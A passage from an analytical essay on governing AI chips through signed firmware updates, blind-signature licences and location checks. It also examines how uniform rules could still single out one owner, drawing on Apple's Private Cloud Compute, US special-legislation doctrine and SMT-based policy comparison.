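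Numbering updates would not be enough to stop key holders from sending different files to different owners. They could sign a lax number 12 for their friends and a strict number 13 for their victim. Each update should therefore include the hash of the one before it, and chips should install updates in order without skipping any. The friends' chips could then not reach number 14 without first installing the strict number 13, and the victim's could not reach 15 without installing 14. A chip that had spent a year in storage would have to install every update it had missed.

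If five of seven key holders must sign each update, any two conflicting updates would share at least three signers, so the guarantee would hold even if attackers broke into two of the seven devices.

Copying the signing keys is a problem for this scheme, because two devices with the same key would keep separate counts and could each sign a different update numbered 12. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping several copies in different places, since destroying all of them would permanently disable the chips. It would be better for each device to generate its own key, which never leaves the device. If a device failed, the remaining key holders could approve a replacement by updating the list of signers.

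Numbered signatures might also help prove that a key holder has not signed a particular update, which Petrie and Aarne consider difficult. Proving this requires evidence from every device that holds the key. A device that numbers its signatures could attest, for example, that it has signed exactly twelve files. If the public log contains all twelve, the device has signed nothing outside the log.

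All of this depends on hardware that sits in the buildings of the key holders, who have a motive to break into it. Witnesses are harder to subvert in this way because other parties hold their keys. Secure hardware and witnesses work well together. Sachde proposes a similar combination for the web, with secure hardware to stop log operators from misusing their keys.

### The 2016 order for one iPhone

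Apple's ordinary software updates work in almost the opposite way, because Apple approves them for one device at a time. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, an updating device sends Apple's server the hashes of the new software, a random number and its unique chip ID (ECID). If Apple still permits that version, the server adds the ECID and signs the result. The approval works only on that device, so nobody can copy an old, vulnerable version from one phone to another. This defends well against rollback, but it also lets Apple approve or refuse software for a single phone.

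In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to use this ability. The FBI wanted to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the December 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, and owned by the attacker's employer. The order called for signed software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. The software had to contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case in March after an outside party helped it unlock the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

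The government presented tying the software to one phone as a safeguard for everybody else, but for an owner worried about being targeted, that restriction is the danger. The government also made its request openly, through a court, and many people sympathised with it. Apple's signature on the software would have been valid.

If a chip accepted only logged, identity-blind updates, its manufacturer could not carry out an order like this quietly or for one customer. It would have to publish the weakened software and offer it to every owner. A court could still demand that, but it would have to justify the effect on all the other owners.

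### Licences that differ for every chip

A chip that needs regular licences can be targeted even if its rules are the same as every other chip's. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip with security blocks that can halt it. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a nonce, a random number intended for a single use, and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for that nonce. After checking the signature, the block raises its allowance, and each operation then uses up a little of it.

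The nonce prevents replay, the reuse of an old licence. Once a licence has been used, the block requires a signature on a new nonce. The nonces have 128 bits, and the paper puts the chance that a new one matches the nonce of any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10⁻²⁵.

The drawback of this protection is that every licence is different. The paper's calculation assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion separate approvals daily. A random nonce contains no information about the chip, but the authority can see which company delivered it and can decline to answer. An alternative version, for blocks without a random number generator, joins the block's permanent ID to a counter and so identifies the chip.

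A broadcast licence would treat every owner alike. The authority would publish a single signed file permitting every chip to run until, for example, 31 March. It could not withhold the file from one owner, because any other owner could pass on a copy. But the chip would need a clock that its owner could not stop or turn back, or the licence would never expire. Building such a clock is hard when the owner controls the chip's power supply and surroundings. Petrie and Aarne mention counting the chip's working cycles instead, but an owner could then secretly leave chips idle and save the unused cycles for later.

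One possible compromise, which the paper does not discuss, is to remove the block ID from the version with a counter. The result would be a numbered broadcast licence. Licence 57, for example, would add a day's allowance to every block in the world, and each block would accept it only once. This would prevent replay without requiring a clock or individual approvals.

This scheme has two weaknesses. First, an owner who collected a year's licences while a chip was switched off could run that chip for a year after the authority stopped issuing them. This would matter little for protection against targeting, but it would matter a great deal if the authority needed to halt all chips in an emergency. Second, a block loses its allowance when it restarts after a power cut, and because it would already have used that day's licence, it would have to wait for the next one. Hourly licences would shorten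 the wait, but a block that burned one antifuse per licence would need about 44,000 antifuses over five years instead of 2,000.

### Licences signed blind

Designers who want to keep the nonces can try to hide who sent each request. The usual tool is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. It lets an authority sign a message without seeing it.

In the RSA version, the authority publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by N, and the authority chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power e and then to the power d returns the original value. The authority's signature on a message m is mᵈ. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power e and seeing whether the result is m.

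To have m signed blind, the owner's computer picks a random number r and sends the authority m × rᵉ. The authority raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ × r. The computer divides by r to get mᵈ, an ordinary signature on m.

With toy values of N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, suppose the message is 5 and the random number is 2. The computer calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The authority computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 33, and sends that back. The computer divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The chip then confirms that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the original message. The authority saw only the 7, which other messages could have produced with other random numbers. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

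Because the authority cannot read what it signs, it cannot attach conditions to an individual licence. The key itself has to determine what a signature permits, so any signature made with a certain key might allow one day's use. Every chip must also rely on the same key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if one is stolen. But if one company had bought a whole batch, the authority could cut that company off by no longer signing with the batch's key, even if the requests were anonymous.

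The off-switch's compact circuit checks a different type of signature, ECDSA, which is much more awkward to blind. Designers would probably have to use another scheme and accept a larger circuit in each block. Requests would also have to go through a relay, because a blinded message still arrives from a network address that could identify the sender.

An authority that cannot tell who is requesting a license will also license stolen chips. If it registers each chip before issuing it licenses anonymously, it can refuse to register stolen chips, but it can also refuse to register a critic's chips.

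### Anonymous location checks

Location checks involve the same conflict between freshness and anonymity. A chip that measures its distance from a landmark server has to send a new random number each time, or its owner could prepare the reply in advance on a machine next door. Aarne and Petrie write that a region lock can be set up so that the landmarks' owner chooses where chips may run but cannot discriminate among devices. That requires signals that do not identify the chip. (It also requires regions large enough to contain many owners, since a region with a single data centre in it identifies the company that runs it.)

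Hiding the sender's network address is harder with location checks than with licences, because a relay adds delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If a relay adds 5 milliseconds, a chip 800 kilometres away would fail the test. Raising the limit to 15 milliseconds would let that chip pass, but also admit a chip 1,500 kilometres away that did not use the relay.

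Even if cryptography hid owners' identities perfectly, an authority could refuse to answer anonymous signals, as Petrie and colleagues worry. Only owners who agreed to identify themselves could then keep their chips running, and the authority could choose among them. Designers could build the chip so that it cannot add its identity to a signal, in which case refusing anonymous signals would stop every chip. But owners could still identify themselves in other ways, such as connecting from a registered address.

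Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting chips accept replies from landmarks run by several states. If one reply were enough, an owner would lose the use of its chips only if every landmark within range refused to reply.

### Apple's non-targetability

The closest equivalent to this protection in use is Apple's system for running AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 announcement of the system, lists "non-targetability" among its five core requirements. This means an attacker should be unable to target particular users' data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which Apple would be more likely to detect. The requirement covers attackers who can tamper with servers in the supply chain or get into the data centres.

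An attacker who has secretly taken over one server and wants to read a certain journalist's requests has to steer those requests to that server. Apple tries to make this impossible by removing any information the attacker could use to do so. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Each request carries a single-use credential, made with an RSA blind signature, which shows that the sender is entitled to the service without identifying the sender. The load balancer, which distributes the work, then picks a small group of servers without access to the user's identity, and the user's device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

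The device guards against altered software by sending data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public, append-only log. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the corresponding update came out first. That delay may be tolerable for a privacy service, but a chip owner would want to read a new ruleset before it took effect.

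Non-targetability protects users' data but does not give anyone a right to compute. Access to Apple's system begins with an identity service that knows both the user and the device. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this service gives eligible devices a long-lived token, which they exchange anonymously for batches of single-use tokens. Apple can block a long-lived token, limit how many single-use tokens it issues, or turn a user away at the start, when it still knows who the user is. If an AI chip obtained its operating licences this way, the authority could not link a licence to a company, but it could still refuse to register the company.

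In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres, the same broad class of hardware that flexHEG would govern. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the extended system keeps the five requirements and adds an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. Google Cloud says that the GPUs are Nvidia's Blackwell models and that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period. Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute. The components that the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed included a transparency log and a relay that hides users' addresses. Relays and logs of this kind can evidently run alongside large AI models.

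The extension also addresses part of an earlier criticism. In *PCC*, a 2024 commentary on the original announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out that attestation gave users only limited assurance because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. On Google's hardware, attestation for the components most able to leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple still fully controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved.

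Trail of Bits also doubted Apple's plan to audit the load balancer statistically, since an attacker who controlled the load balancer could probably fake the statistics. The same problem would arise with AI chips if the evidence that the licensing authority refused nobody unfairly came from the authority's own figures.

Dittmar and colleagues tested how closely the running system matched its description. According to Apple's documentation, its servers checked whether the two kinds of token belonged together, but requests still went through when the researchers swapped tokens between two Macs. They could use a single-use token two to five times. The server also accepted a long-lived token after they overwrote its signature with zeros, even though Apple's published source code contains a signature check.

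Those faults mostly let users do more than they should, but another feature affects anonymity. Apple's software derives part of each single-use token from the long-lived token and a stored random value. Anyone with both tokens and the random value could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three only to the server that handles the request. In a chip licensing system, linking requests this way could reveal how many chips an owner had and when they were running.

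The researchers reported their findings before publication. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks, according to conference slides by Dittmar and colleagues. The researchers had found the discrepancies by altering tokens on their own machines and watching how Apple's servers responded. Chip owners would need similar freedom to experiment, because reading the published code would not have revealed that the servers were skipping a check.

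## Rules that name nobody but hit one owner

Even when key holders must send every chip the same rules, and those rules can't refer to owners' identities, the key holders can still choose what the rules restrict. Companies buy different chips, build clusters of different sizes and train models in different ways, so a rule can harm just one company by banning something only that company does. The description of the banned activity then serves as a neutral-sounding proxy for the company's name. Such an update can carry valid signatures, appear in the public log and apply to the whole fleet.

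### What can stand in for a name

Most of the properties that the designers hope a guarantee processor will check could serve as a proxy for a particular owner. Petrie and colleagues list the computation and data behind a model, its architecture, the training techniques, the chip's location and the way chips connect into clusters. A safety rule might reasonably refer to any of these.

Chip model is the simplest proxy for an owner. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, Google uses its own TPU chips and Amazon its own Trainium chips, while Meta and Microsoft rely mainly on Nvidia. A rule that slowed TPUs would mostly affect Google and its cloud customers. A rule about network layout could have much the same effect without mentioning a chip. Google wires TPUs into large grids in which each chip connects directly to its neighbours, whereas big Nvidia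 clusters usually pass data through switches. A limit on grids of several thousand chips would therefore affect Google and few others.

Location checks usually show only which country a chip is in, but Petrie and colleagues note that these checks can be very precise if the landmark server is close to the chip. A landmark built next to a data centre could therefore single out that site.

A model's architecture and training method can come close to identifying its developer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, disclosed that its V3 model has 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and a rule could specify that number. Most leading developers no longer publish such details, but an authority could learn them from the records that chips produce to verify a company's claims, if it received those records in full.

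Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the other states could pass a rule that throttles a chip or model used mainly by a single state. They also see why some states might accept that risk. A supermajority that can restrain any single state protects against one state becoming too powerful, and a state that doesn't know whether it will be the one restrained may think this protection is worth the risk.

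A ban on such rules would need a precise definition of neutrality, and Aarne and Petrie doubt anyone can write one. One difficulty is that every effective rule burdens some owners more than others, so the definition has to specify how much inequality is acceptable and what baseline to measure it against.

### A worked example

Suppose five companies each run one cluster of identical chips. A new rule halves the speed of every cluster in a certain size range. The last three columns show each company's share of the total loss under three versions of the rule.

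| Company | Chips | Share of all chips | Above 200,000 | Above 100,000 | Between 160,000 and 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400,000 | 46.5% | 100% | 54.8% | 0% |
| Birch | 180,000 | 20.9% | 0% | 24.7% | 100% |
| Cedar | 150,000 | 17.4% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| Dogwood | 90,000 | 10.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Elm | 40,000 | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the threshold at 200,000, only Alder loses capacity, the equivalent of 200,000 chips. With the threshold at 100,000, Alder still loses 200,000, but Birch also loses 90,000 and Cedar 75,000. The bracket in the last column applies only to Birch, and it is hard to think of a safety reason for slowing Birch while Alder runs a cluster more than twice as large at full speed.

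Alder owns 46.5% of the chips, so it would bear 46.5% of the burden even if the rule slowed every cluster. In the middle version it bears 54.8%, about 1.2 times its share of the chips. With the threshold at 200,000, the ratio is 2.15.

### How few companies a real threshold would touch

Real clusters are nearly as easy to tell apart. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known AI data centres at the end of November 2026, and who it lists as using them. It gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed.

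| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | OpenAI, Microsoft |

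A threshold of 1.2 million H100-equivalents would affect only SpaceXAI, one of 1 million would affect SpaceXAI and Oracle, and one of 750,000 would affect five owners. A bracket from 800,000 to 900,000 would affect only Amazon.

Which owners a limit affects depends on the unit of measurement as much as the number. A limit of 1 million H100-equivalents applies to SpaceXAI and Oracle, while a limit of 1,000 megawatts applies to SpaceXAI and Amazon. Both seem like reasonable definitions of a very large data centre, and key holders could choose between them based on which company they disliked.

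Google doesn't appear in the table, although Epoch AI found that it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Its chips are spread over more than a dozen sites, so it might exceed a size limit if the rule counts several linked campuses as one cluster, but it would not if the rule counts each campus separately.

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects its figures for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the smaller sites could be wrong. It also warns that a data centre is not always a single training cluster. Key holders with access to chip records would have better numbers, so they could set a threshold more accurately than outsiders could check it.

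Ownership of AI chips overall is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies that a rule hurts may not be the owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats use separately from ownership, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use. The 1,000-megawatt limit would hit sites belonging to two unrelated owners, SpaceXAI and Amazon, but Anthropic uses both sites.

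### Laws that described one city

American state legislatures have had a similar problem for almost two centuries. Early in the nineteenth century they spent much of their time passing laws for particular people and companies, such as divorces, charters and subsidies. *State Constitutional Prohibitions on Special Laws* (Long, 2012) reports that private laws made up nearly 90% of the Indiana legislature's output in 1849–50. After well-connected canal and railway companies drew many states into ruinous investments, voters adopted constitutional clauses that banned "special" laws and required general ones wherever possible. Most state constitutions still contain such a clause.

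Legislatures soon learned to describe a city by its population instead of naming it. By 1902 Ohio had divided its cities into classes so narrow that each of the eleven largest had its own, and a law for "cities of the first grade of the first class" applied only to Cincinnati. The Ohio Supreme Court struck down the system that year.

Courts developed a test for the crudest cases, which is whether the law applies to a closed class. Better Balance's *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints* (2017) explains that a closed class is one that nothing can join in future, often because the law ties membership to a historical fact. Arizona's legislature once restricted towns that, in the 1980 census, had fewer than 10,000 people and lay in a county of more than 1.2 million. Long notes that this description fitted twelve towns, all in one county. Later population changes could not add or remove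 any towns, and the Arizona Supreme Court struck the law down in 1990.

A class can be open to new members and still have only one. New York's highest court allowed a tax benefit that went only to the Museum of Modern Art, reasoning that the class might someday expand. Alaska's supreme court allowed a pollution measure that applied to only two mines. Long counts at least 29 states whose courts uphold a law if it has any reasonable purpose, or apply a similarly lenient test. One is Illinois, whose constitution expressly requires judges to decide whether a general law would have worked.

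On this record, the bans worked poorly as a court-enforced restraint. Long suspects that no coherent test is possible, because a benefit for one class is also a burden on everyone outside it. *State Constitutional Restrictions on Special Legislation as Structural Restraints* views the doctrine more favourably, arguing that most of it is aimed at evasion by legislatures and that courts have mistaken it for a protection of individual rights. *Contesting State Capture* (2025) argues that state courts should examine laws more strictly when private interests appear to have captured the legislature.

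Federal law offers even less protection. In 2016 the US Supreme Court upheld a statute that changed the rules for a single pending lawsuit, which Congress had identified by its docket number, much as a rule update could identify a chip by its serial number. *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* criticises the decision for letting Congress pick the winner of a particular case.

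### The tariff for Swiss cattle

A classic example from international trade is Germany's 1902 tariff, which had a special entry for large dappled mountain cattle or brown cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for at least a month each year at 800 metres or higher. Germany wanted to lower the duty on Swiss cattle, but it had promised to give other countries any concession it made on the same product. Dutch and Danish farmers had no mountains, so the description excluded their cattle from the lower rate without naming a country.

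No court ruled on the cattle. In 1981 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, found that Spain had discriminated against Brazil by charging a 7% duty on the types of unroasted coffee that Brazil mainly exported while letting milder types in free. The panel considered them all the same product. In 1989, however, another GATT panel rejected Canada's complaint about a Japanese duty on certain softwood lumber, because countries have wide freedom in how they classify goods.

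In both cases the panel had to decide which differences between products mattered. A guarantee processor can measure the equivalent of altitude, but it cannot determine why the rule includes altitude.

### The case for general rules

In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton made the fullest argument for requiring laws to be general. They thought majority rule encourages a winning coalition to tax everyone and spend the money on itself. They proposed a constitutional rule that laws must treat everyone alike, which would prevent the coalition from choosing policies that favour one group.

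Suppose, using invented numbers, that the allies and rivals of the people who hold the chips' keys each get a benefit of 5 if nobody faces restrictions, and 6 if everyone obeys a safety rule. If only the rivals have to obey it, the allies get 9 and the rivals get 2. Key holders who can discriminate will restrict only the rivals, for a total benefit of 11. If they must treat both groups alike, they will apply the rule to everyone, which gives their allies 6 and raises the total to 12. Equal treatment also gives companies less reason to spend money on getting into the favoured group.

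The main reason to want uniform rules on chips is political accountability. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1949 Supreme Court case, which Long cites, that officials who can apply a law to only a few people escape the retribution they would face if it affected larger numbers.

The serious objection to requiring general rules is that generality doesn't settle what has to be equal. In the worked example, a cap of 200,000 chips per cluster and a 10% slowdown of every chip are both the same for all five companies. But the whole loss from the cap falls on Alder, while the slowdown takes from each company in proportion to its size. A coalition limited to general rules can still choose the one that suits it. Buchanan and Congleton's argument works best when the groups are similar, as in the example with 5s and 6s, but AI companies differ greatly in size and equipment. Requiring general rules therefore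 removes the easiest ways to target an owner and shifts the dispute to what the rule should hold equal.

### Limits that a chip could enforce

A chip's fixed acceptance check can at least reduce that choice, most simply by limiting rules to a short list of attributes. Four yes-or-no attributes could be enough to single out one owner among sixteen, so the list has to be very short. Total operations and the number of linked chips are probably the best candidates. Leaving out chip model, location, network layout and architecture would remove most of the proxies described above, but it would also prevent some useful safety rules.

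Even a list of two attributes can leave room to target one owner. Counting chips of different models requires a conversion table, such as Epoch AI's H100-equivalents. Doubling the figure for a TPU would halve the number of TPUs that Google could link together. The table should be stored in memory that updates can't change, or the rule should count operations instead.

The check could also reject brackets by requiring that a smaller cluster never face a stricter rule than a larger one. A simple cap already meets this requirement. Key holders could then restrict a cluster only by restricting every larger cluster at least as much. To reach Meta with a limit on H100-equivalents, for example, they would also have to slow SpaceXAI, Oracle and Amazon. The largest owner could still be targeted alone, but it is also the most likely to have influence over the key holders.

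Designers can also easily prevent rules that apply only to a closed class, such as clusters that existed last January, by giving the rule language no term for a past date.

Requiring round thresholds would make it harder to adjust a rule so that it hits only one owner. Suppose the chip accepts only numbers that begin with 1, 2 or 5 followed by zeros. Near the top of Epoch AI's list, the permitted thresholds would then be 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would affect at least five owners, 1 million, which would affect two, and 2 million, which would affect none. No permitted threshold would affect SpaceXAI alone. That is partly luck, and would change if Oracle's site shrank slightly or SpaceXAI's grew to 2 million. Round thresholds are also less precise, but lawmakers already use them. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶.

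A notice period between publishing a rule and enforcing it makes it harder to predict which owners the rule will affect. In mid-October 2025, Microsoft's Atlanta site was the only one in Epoch AI's data with more than 350,000 H100-equivalents, so a limit at that level would have affected only Microsoft if enforced immediately. With six months' notice, it would also have affected Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had passed 350,000 by mid-April 2026.

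Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a limit set just below that site's size might not affect any other owner for a long time. Key holders can also target data centers that don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists one planned site above 2,000 megawatts, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, due in 2028. A 2,000-megawatt limit announced two years ahead would be a round number and public, but it would still target only Microsoft.

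Advance notice also gives owners time to avoid a rule. Alder could divide its cluster into two of 200,000 chips, but it could then no longer use all its chips in one training run. Chip makers avoid export controls too. After the United States set performance limits in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips for China, and the government had to revise the limits a year later. Aarne and Petrie think the revision covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. If the permitted values had been in read-only memory, a correction might have had to wait for new hardware.

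### Counting the owners affected

All of these limits restrict how key holders write a rule. A test of effect would instead check which owners a rule burdens, for example by requiring that every new restriction affect at least three unrelated owners. No chip can apply this test by itself. It can measure its own workload and cluster, but it can't tell who owns other chips or whether two companies have the same parent. Petrie and colleagues say that a guarantee processor cannot even verify who really benefits from the computation it checks.

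People would therefore have to run the test of effect, using a registry of chips. Aarne and Petrie already want such a registry for other purposes, including inspecting chips for tampering and identifying who is responsible for a violation. It would record each chip's owner, and inspectors would make random visits to confirm that the owner still controlled the chip. The test would also need the names of parent companies and major tenants, or it would miss cases like Anthropic's use of sites owned by SpaceXAI and Amazon.

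Simply counting owners would be easy to defeat. Suppose a rule slows a chip model that makes up all of Alder's 400,000 chips and that four small firms use in clusters of 1,000. The rule affects five owners, but Alder bears 99% of the burden. Economists have a standard way to allow for this when they measure how concentrated a market is. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the owners' shares of the burden, the effective number of owners is:

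```
N = 1 / (b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + ...)
```

N is 1.02 for the rule on Alder's chip model, 2.5 for the threshold of 100,000 chips in the worked example, and 3.3 for a rule that halves the speed of every cluster. Requiring N to be at least 4 would block even that last rule, because Alder owns so much of the market. It would make more sense to compare a rule's N with the N for an equal slowdown of all chips.

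A reviewer could calculate N from the registry and sign a certificate stating it. The acceptance check would require this certificate along with the key holders' signatures. The chip could verify the reviewer's signature but not the figure, so the reviewer would need to be independent of the key holders. The registry also creates a risk, because key holders could use the same records to write a rule that hits a particular company. Governments might also press companies to falsify their entries, which Aarne and Petrie mention as a way to hide chips.

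A rule that affects only one owner may still be made in good faith. If one company is far ahead of the rest and its next training run is dangerous, any rule that stops the run will affect that company alone. A requirement, without exceptions, that every rule affect at least three owners would protect the leader in the situation that most worries flexHEG's designers. In *Legislative Design and the Controllable Costs of Special Legislation*, Zoldan regards laws that single people out as constitutionally suspect but accepts that they can do good as well as harm.

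According to a guide from the Minnesota House, the state's courts allow a class to have a single member, but the fewer members it has, the more closely they look for evasion. A chip could follow the same principle by making narrow rules harder to pass. For example, an update whose certificate shows a broad effect might need five signatures out of seven, while one that falls mainly on a single owner might need all seven and a longer notice period. This seems better than a fixed minimum class size, and better than leaving everything to the reviewer's judgement, which in most American states has come to mean accepting almost any reason the legislature offers.

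### Secret tests inside public rules

Owners can check a rule for proxies only if they can read it. Dalrymple wants policies to be public "to a certain extent" but would let them include confidential data for evaluating models. Confidentiality is useful here because a developer who knows the questions in a safety test can train a model to pass it. A rule might therefore publicly require a score of 90% on a certain test before a large model can run, but keep the questions encrypted.

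Whoever writes the test questions could choose ones that single out one developer. Many chatbots correctly name their developer when asked, so a single question could identify whose model was being tested. A subtler method would be to choose harmless questions that one company's model is known to refuse. The rule would be uniform and public, and the company would know only that its model had failed.

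A published hash of the questions would prove that every developer faced the same test, and key holders could promise to release the questions when the test expired. This would eventually expose an unfair test, but the victim might already have lost months of work. It would be better to let a few auditors, some chosen by the developers, read the questions in advance. The auditors could also run the test on every leading model and publish the scores. A large gap in scores would need an explanation, though one model may do worse simply because it is more dangerous.

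The chip could limit the damage by accepting secret data only as questions and answers, never as instructions. It could also require a second test, written by a different author, before blocking a model. A list of models approved as safe raises a related problem because it is in effect a list of companies.

### Government chips outside the fleet

Uniform rules restrain key holders only if a bad rule would hurt the key holders too. A government whose own chips are outside the fleet could halve the speed of every commercial cluster in the country while keeping its own data centres at full speed. It could then offer capacity in those data centres to companies it liked. Every chip in the fleet would have the same rules, so a reviewer who looked only at the fleet would find the burden evenly spread.

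The US Congress had a similar advantage for decades, because it exempted itself from many of the workplace laws it imposed on other employers. It applied a number of them to itself only in 1995, through the Congressional Accountability Act.

The flexHEG proposals don't require an exemption for government or military data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding guarantee processors to them, and think this could matter more for international trust than checking commercial data centres. The government and military sites could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short statements that they had complied. But a state may hesitate to put military computers under rules that other states can change. Aarne and Petrie also concede that nobody could conclusively prove a government had no secret data centres.

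One partial remedy would be to make governments install new restrictions first. The acceptance check could reject a new restriction until the public log contained attestations that the key holders' own declared data centres had installed it. A government could still declare only one small site, so the registry would also need to cover government chips, and inspectors would need permission to visit the sites that house them.

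## Updates that can only loosen limits

An update can hurt an owner most directly by forbidding something the owner's chips could do before. A loosen-only rule prevents this by letting updates add permissions but never remove them, so a chip keeps every permission it had when it was sold.

Aarne and Petrie think a requirement that updates only loosen limits would be easier to build than most restrictions on future rules. They also think it is the wrong choice in many cases, because the people who set the rules could never tighten them in response to bad news.

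### What counts as loosening

Let Allowed(R) be the set of all workloads that a ruleset R lets a chip run. A chip with a loosen-only rule accepts a new ruleset only if:

```
Allowed(old) ⊆ Allowed(new)
```

The new ruleset must allow everything the old one allowed. An update passes if it changes the wording of the rules but not their effect, because both versions then allow the same things. The chip needs to store only its current ruleset, because if version 3 allows everything version 2 did, and version 2 allows everything version 1 did, then version 3 allows everything version 1 did.

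The definition of a workload has to include the conditions under which it runs, or key holders could tighten the rules indirectly. Suppose the old rules let an owner run a job at full speed without reporting it. The chip should reject a new ruleset that allows the job only at half speed, or only after a report to an authority, because that would take away an option the owner had.

If the rules are just a list of numbers, as in the simple acceptance check described earlier, the comparison takes two extra lines:

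```
for each parameter p:
    if new[p] < rules[p]:    reject
```

The floors in that check are a milder form of a loosen-only rule. They let key holders lower a parameter as far as its floor, whereas a loosen-only rule doesn't let them lower it at all.

### Letting owners refuse updates

Designers could get much the same result without comparing rulesets by making updates optional. Aarne and Petrie point out that owners would then install only the updates that gave them more options. For updates to be optional, the chips could not have expiry dates or licences that require the latest version. This approach also works when updates contain ordinary code, which no fixed check could reliably assess.

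An owner must accept or reject an update as a whole, so key holders can combine a looser limit with a new requirement. For example, an update might raise the training cap tenfold but also require a report on every run. Many owners would accept that, and rollback protection would then stop them from returning to the old rules.

Other chips can also make an update hard to refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips used for research could withhold advanced models from any device that can't attest to running newer firmware. An owner who refused the newer firmware could still run everything the old rules allowed, but might not be able to get up-to-date models.

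A government can also order companies within its reach to install an update that tightens their chips' limits. Making updates voluntary doesn't protect owners from such an order, but a chip built to compare new limits with its existing ones would reject the update no matter who had ordered it.

### Proving that one ruleset allows at least as much as another

Comparing rulesets is harder when they combine several conditions, because no one can test every possible workload. Cloud computing companies have the same problem with access policies, which state who may read or change which files. To compare two policies, Amazon Web Services (AWS) turns each into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A program called an SMT solver then searches for a request that the first policy allows and the second denies. If it proves that none exists, the second policy allows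 at least as much as the first.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Amazon's tool for this, Zelkova. In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam paper and teaching assistants read the paper and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows everything X does. The reverse is false, because Y would also let a stranger download the class list.

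A chip could compare rulesets in the same way. Here is an invented ruleset with two possible updates:

```
Old:        operations <= 10^25  OR  chips <= 1,000

Update A:   operations <= 10^25  OR  chips <= 1,000
            OR  (operations <= 10^27  AND  passed_safety_test)

Update B:   operations <= 10^26  AND  chips <= 50,000
```

Update A passes because it keeps both of the old permissions and adds a third, for large runs of models that have passed a safety test. Update B fails because it changes "or" to "and", even though both of its numbers are higher than before. The solver might return a run of 10²⁴ operations on 60,000 chips, which the old rules allowed because it was small. Update B would block it for using too many chips.

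Mistakes like this are easy to make. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three simpler rules. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool reports that it is less permissive, because a rule against viewing private photos now also applies to their owners. After the developer moves the private-photo exception into the rule about public photos, the tool reports that the versions are equivalent.

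Amazon's customers usually worry about the opposite problem, a new policy that allows too much. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a command, CheckNoNewAccess, that compares an updated policy with the existing one and returns PASS if the update grants no new access and FAIL if it does. Swapping the two policies would turn this into a loosen-only check, since it would then pass only if the old policy allowed nothing that the new one forbids.

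### Rule languages that make comparison possible

These tools work because the policy languages lack many features. Amazon's access policies have no loops, and they can compare numbers but not do arithmetic with them. They allow wildcards in text, such as "every file whose name begins with Exam", which makes the worst cases extremely slow to solve. In practice, Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. A chip's rules would have little need for text patterns, so designers could leave wildcards out.

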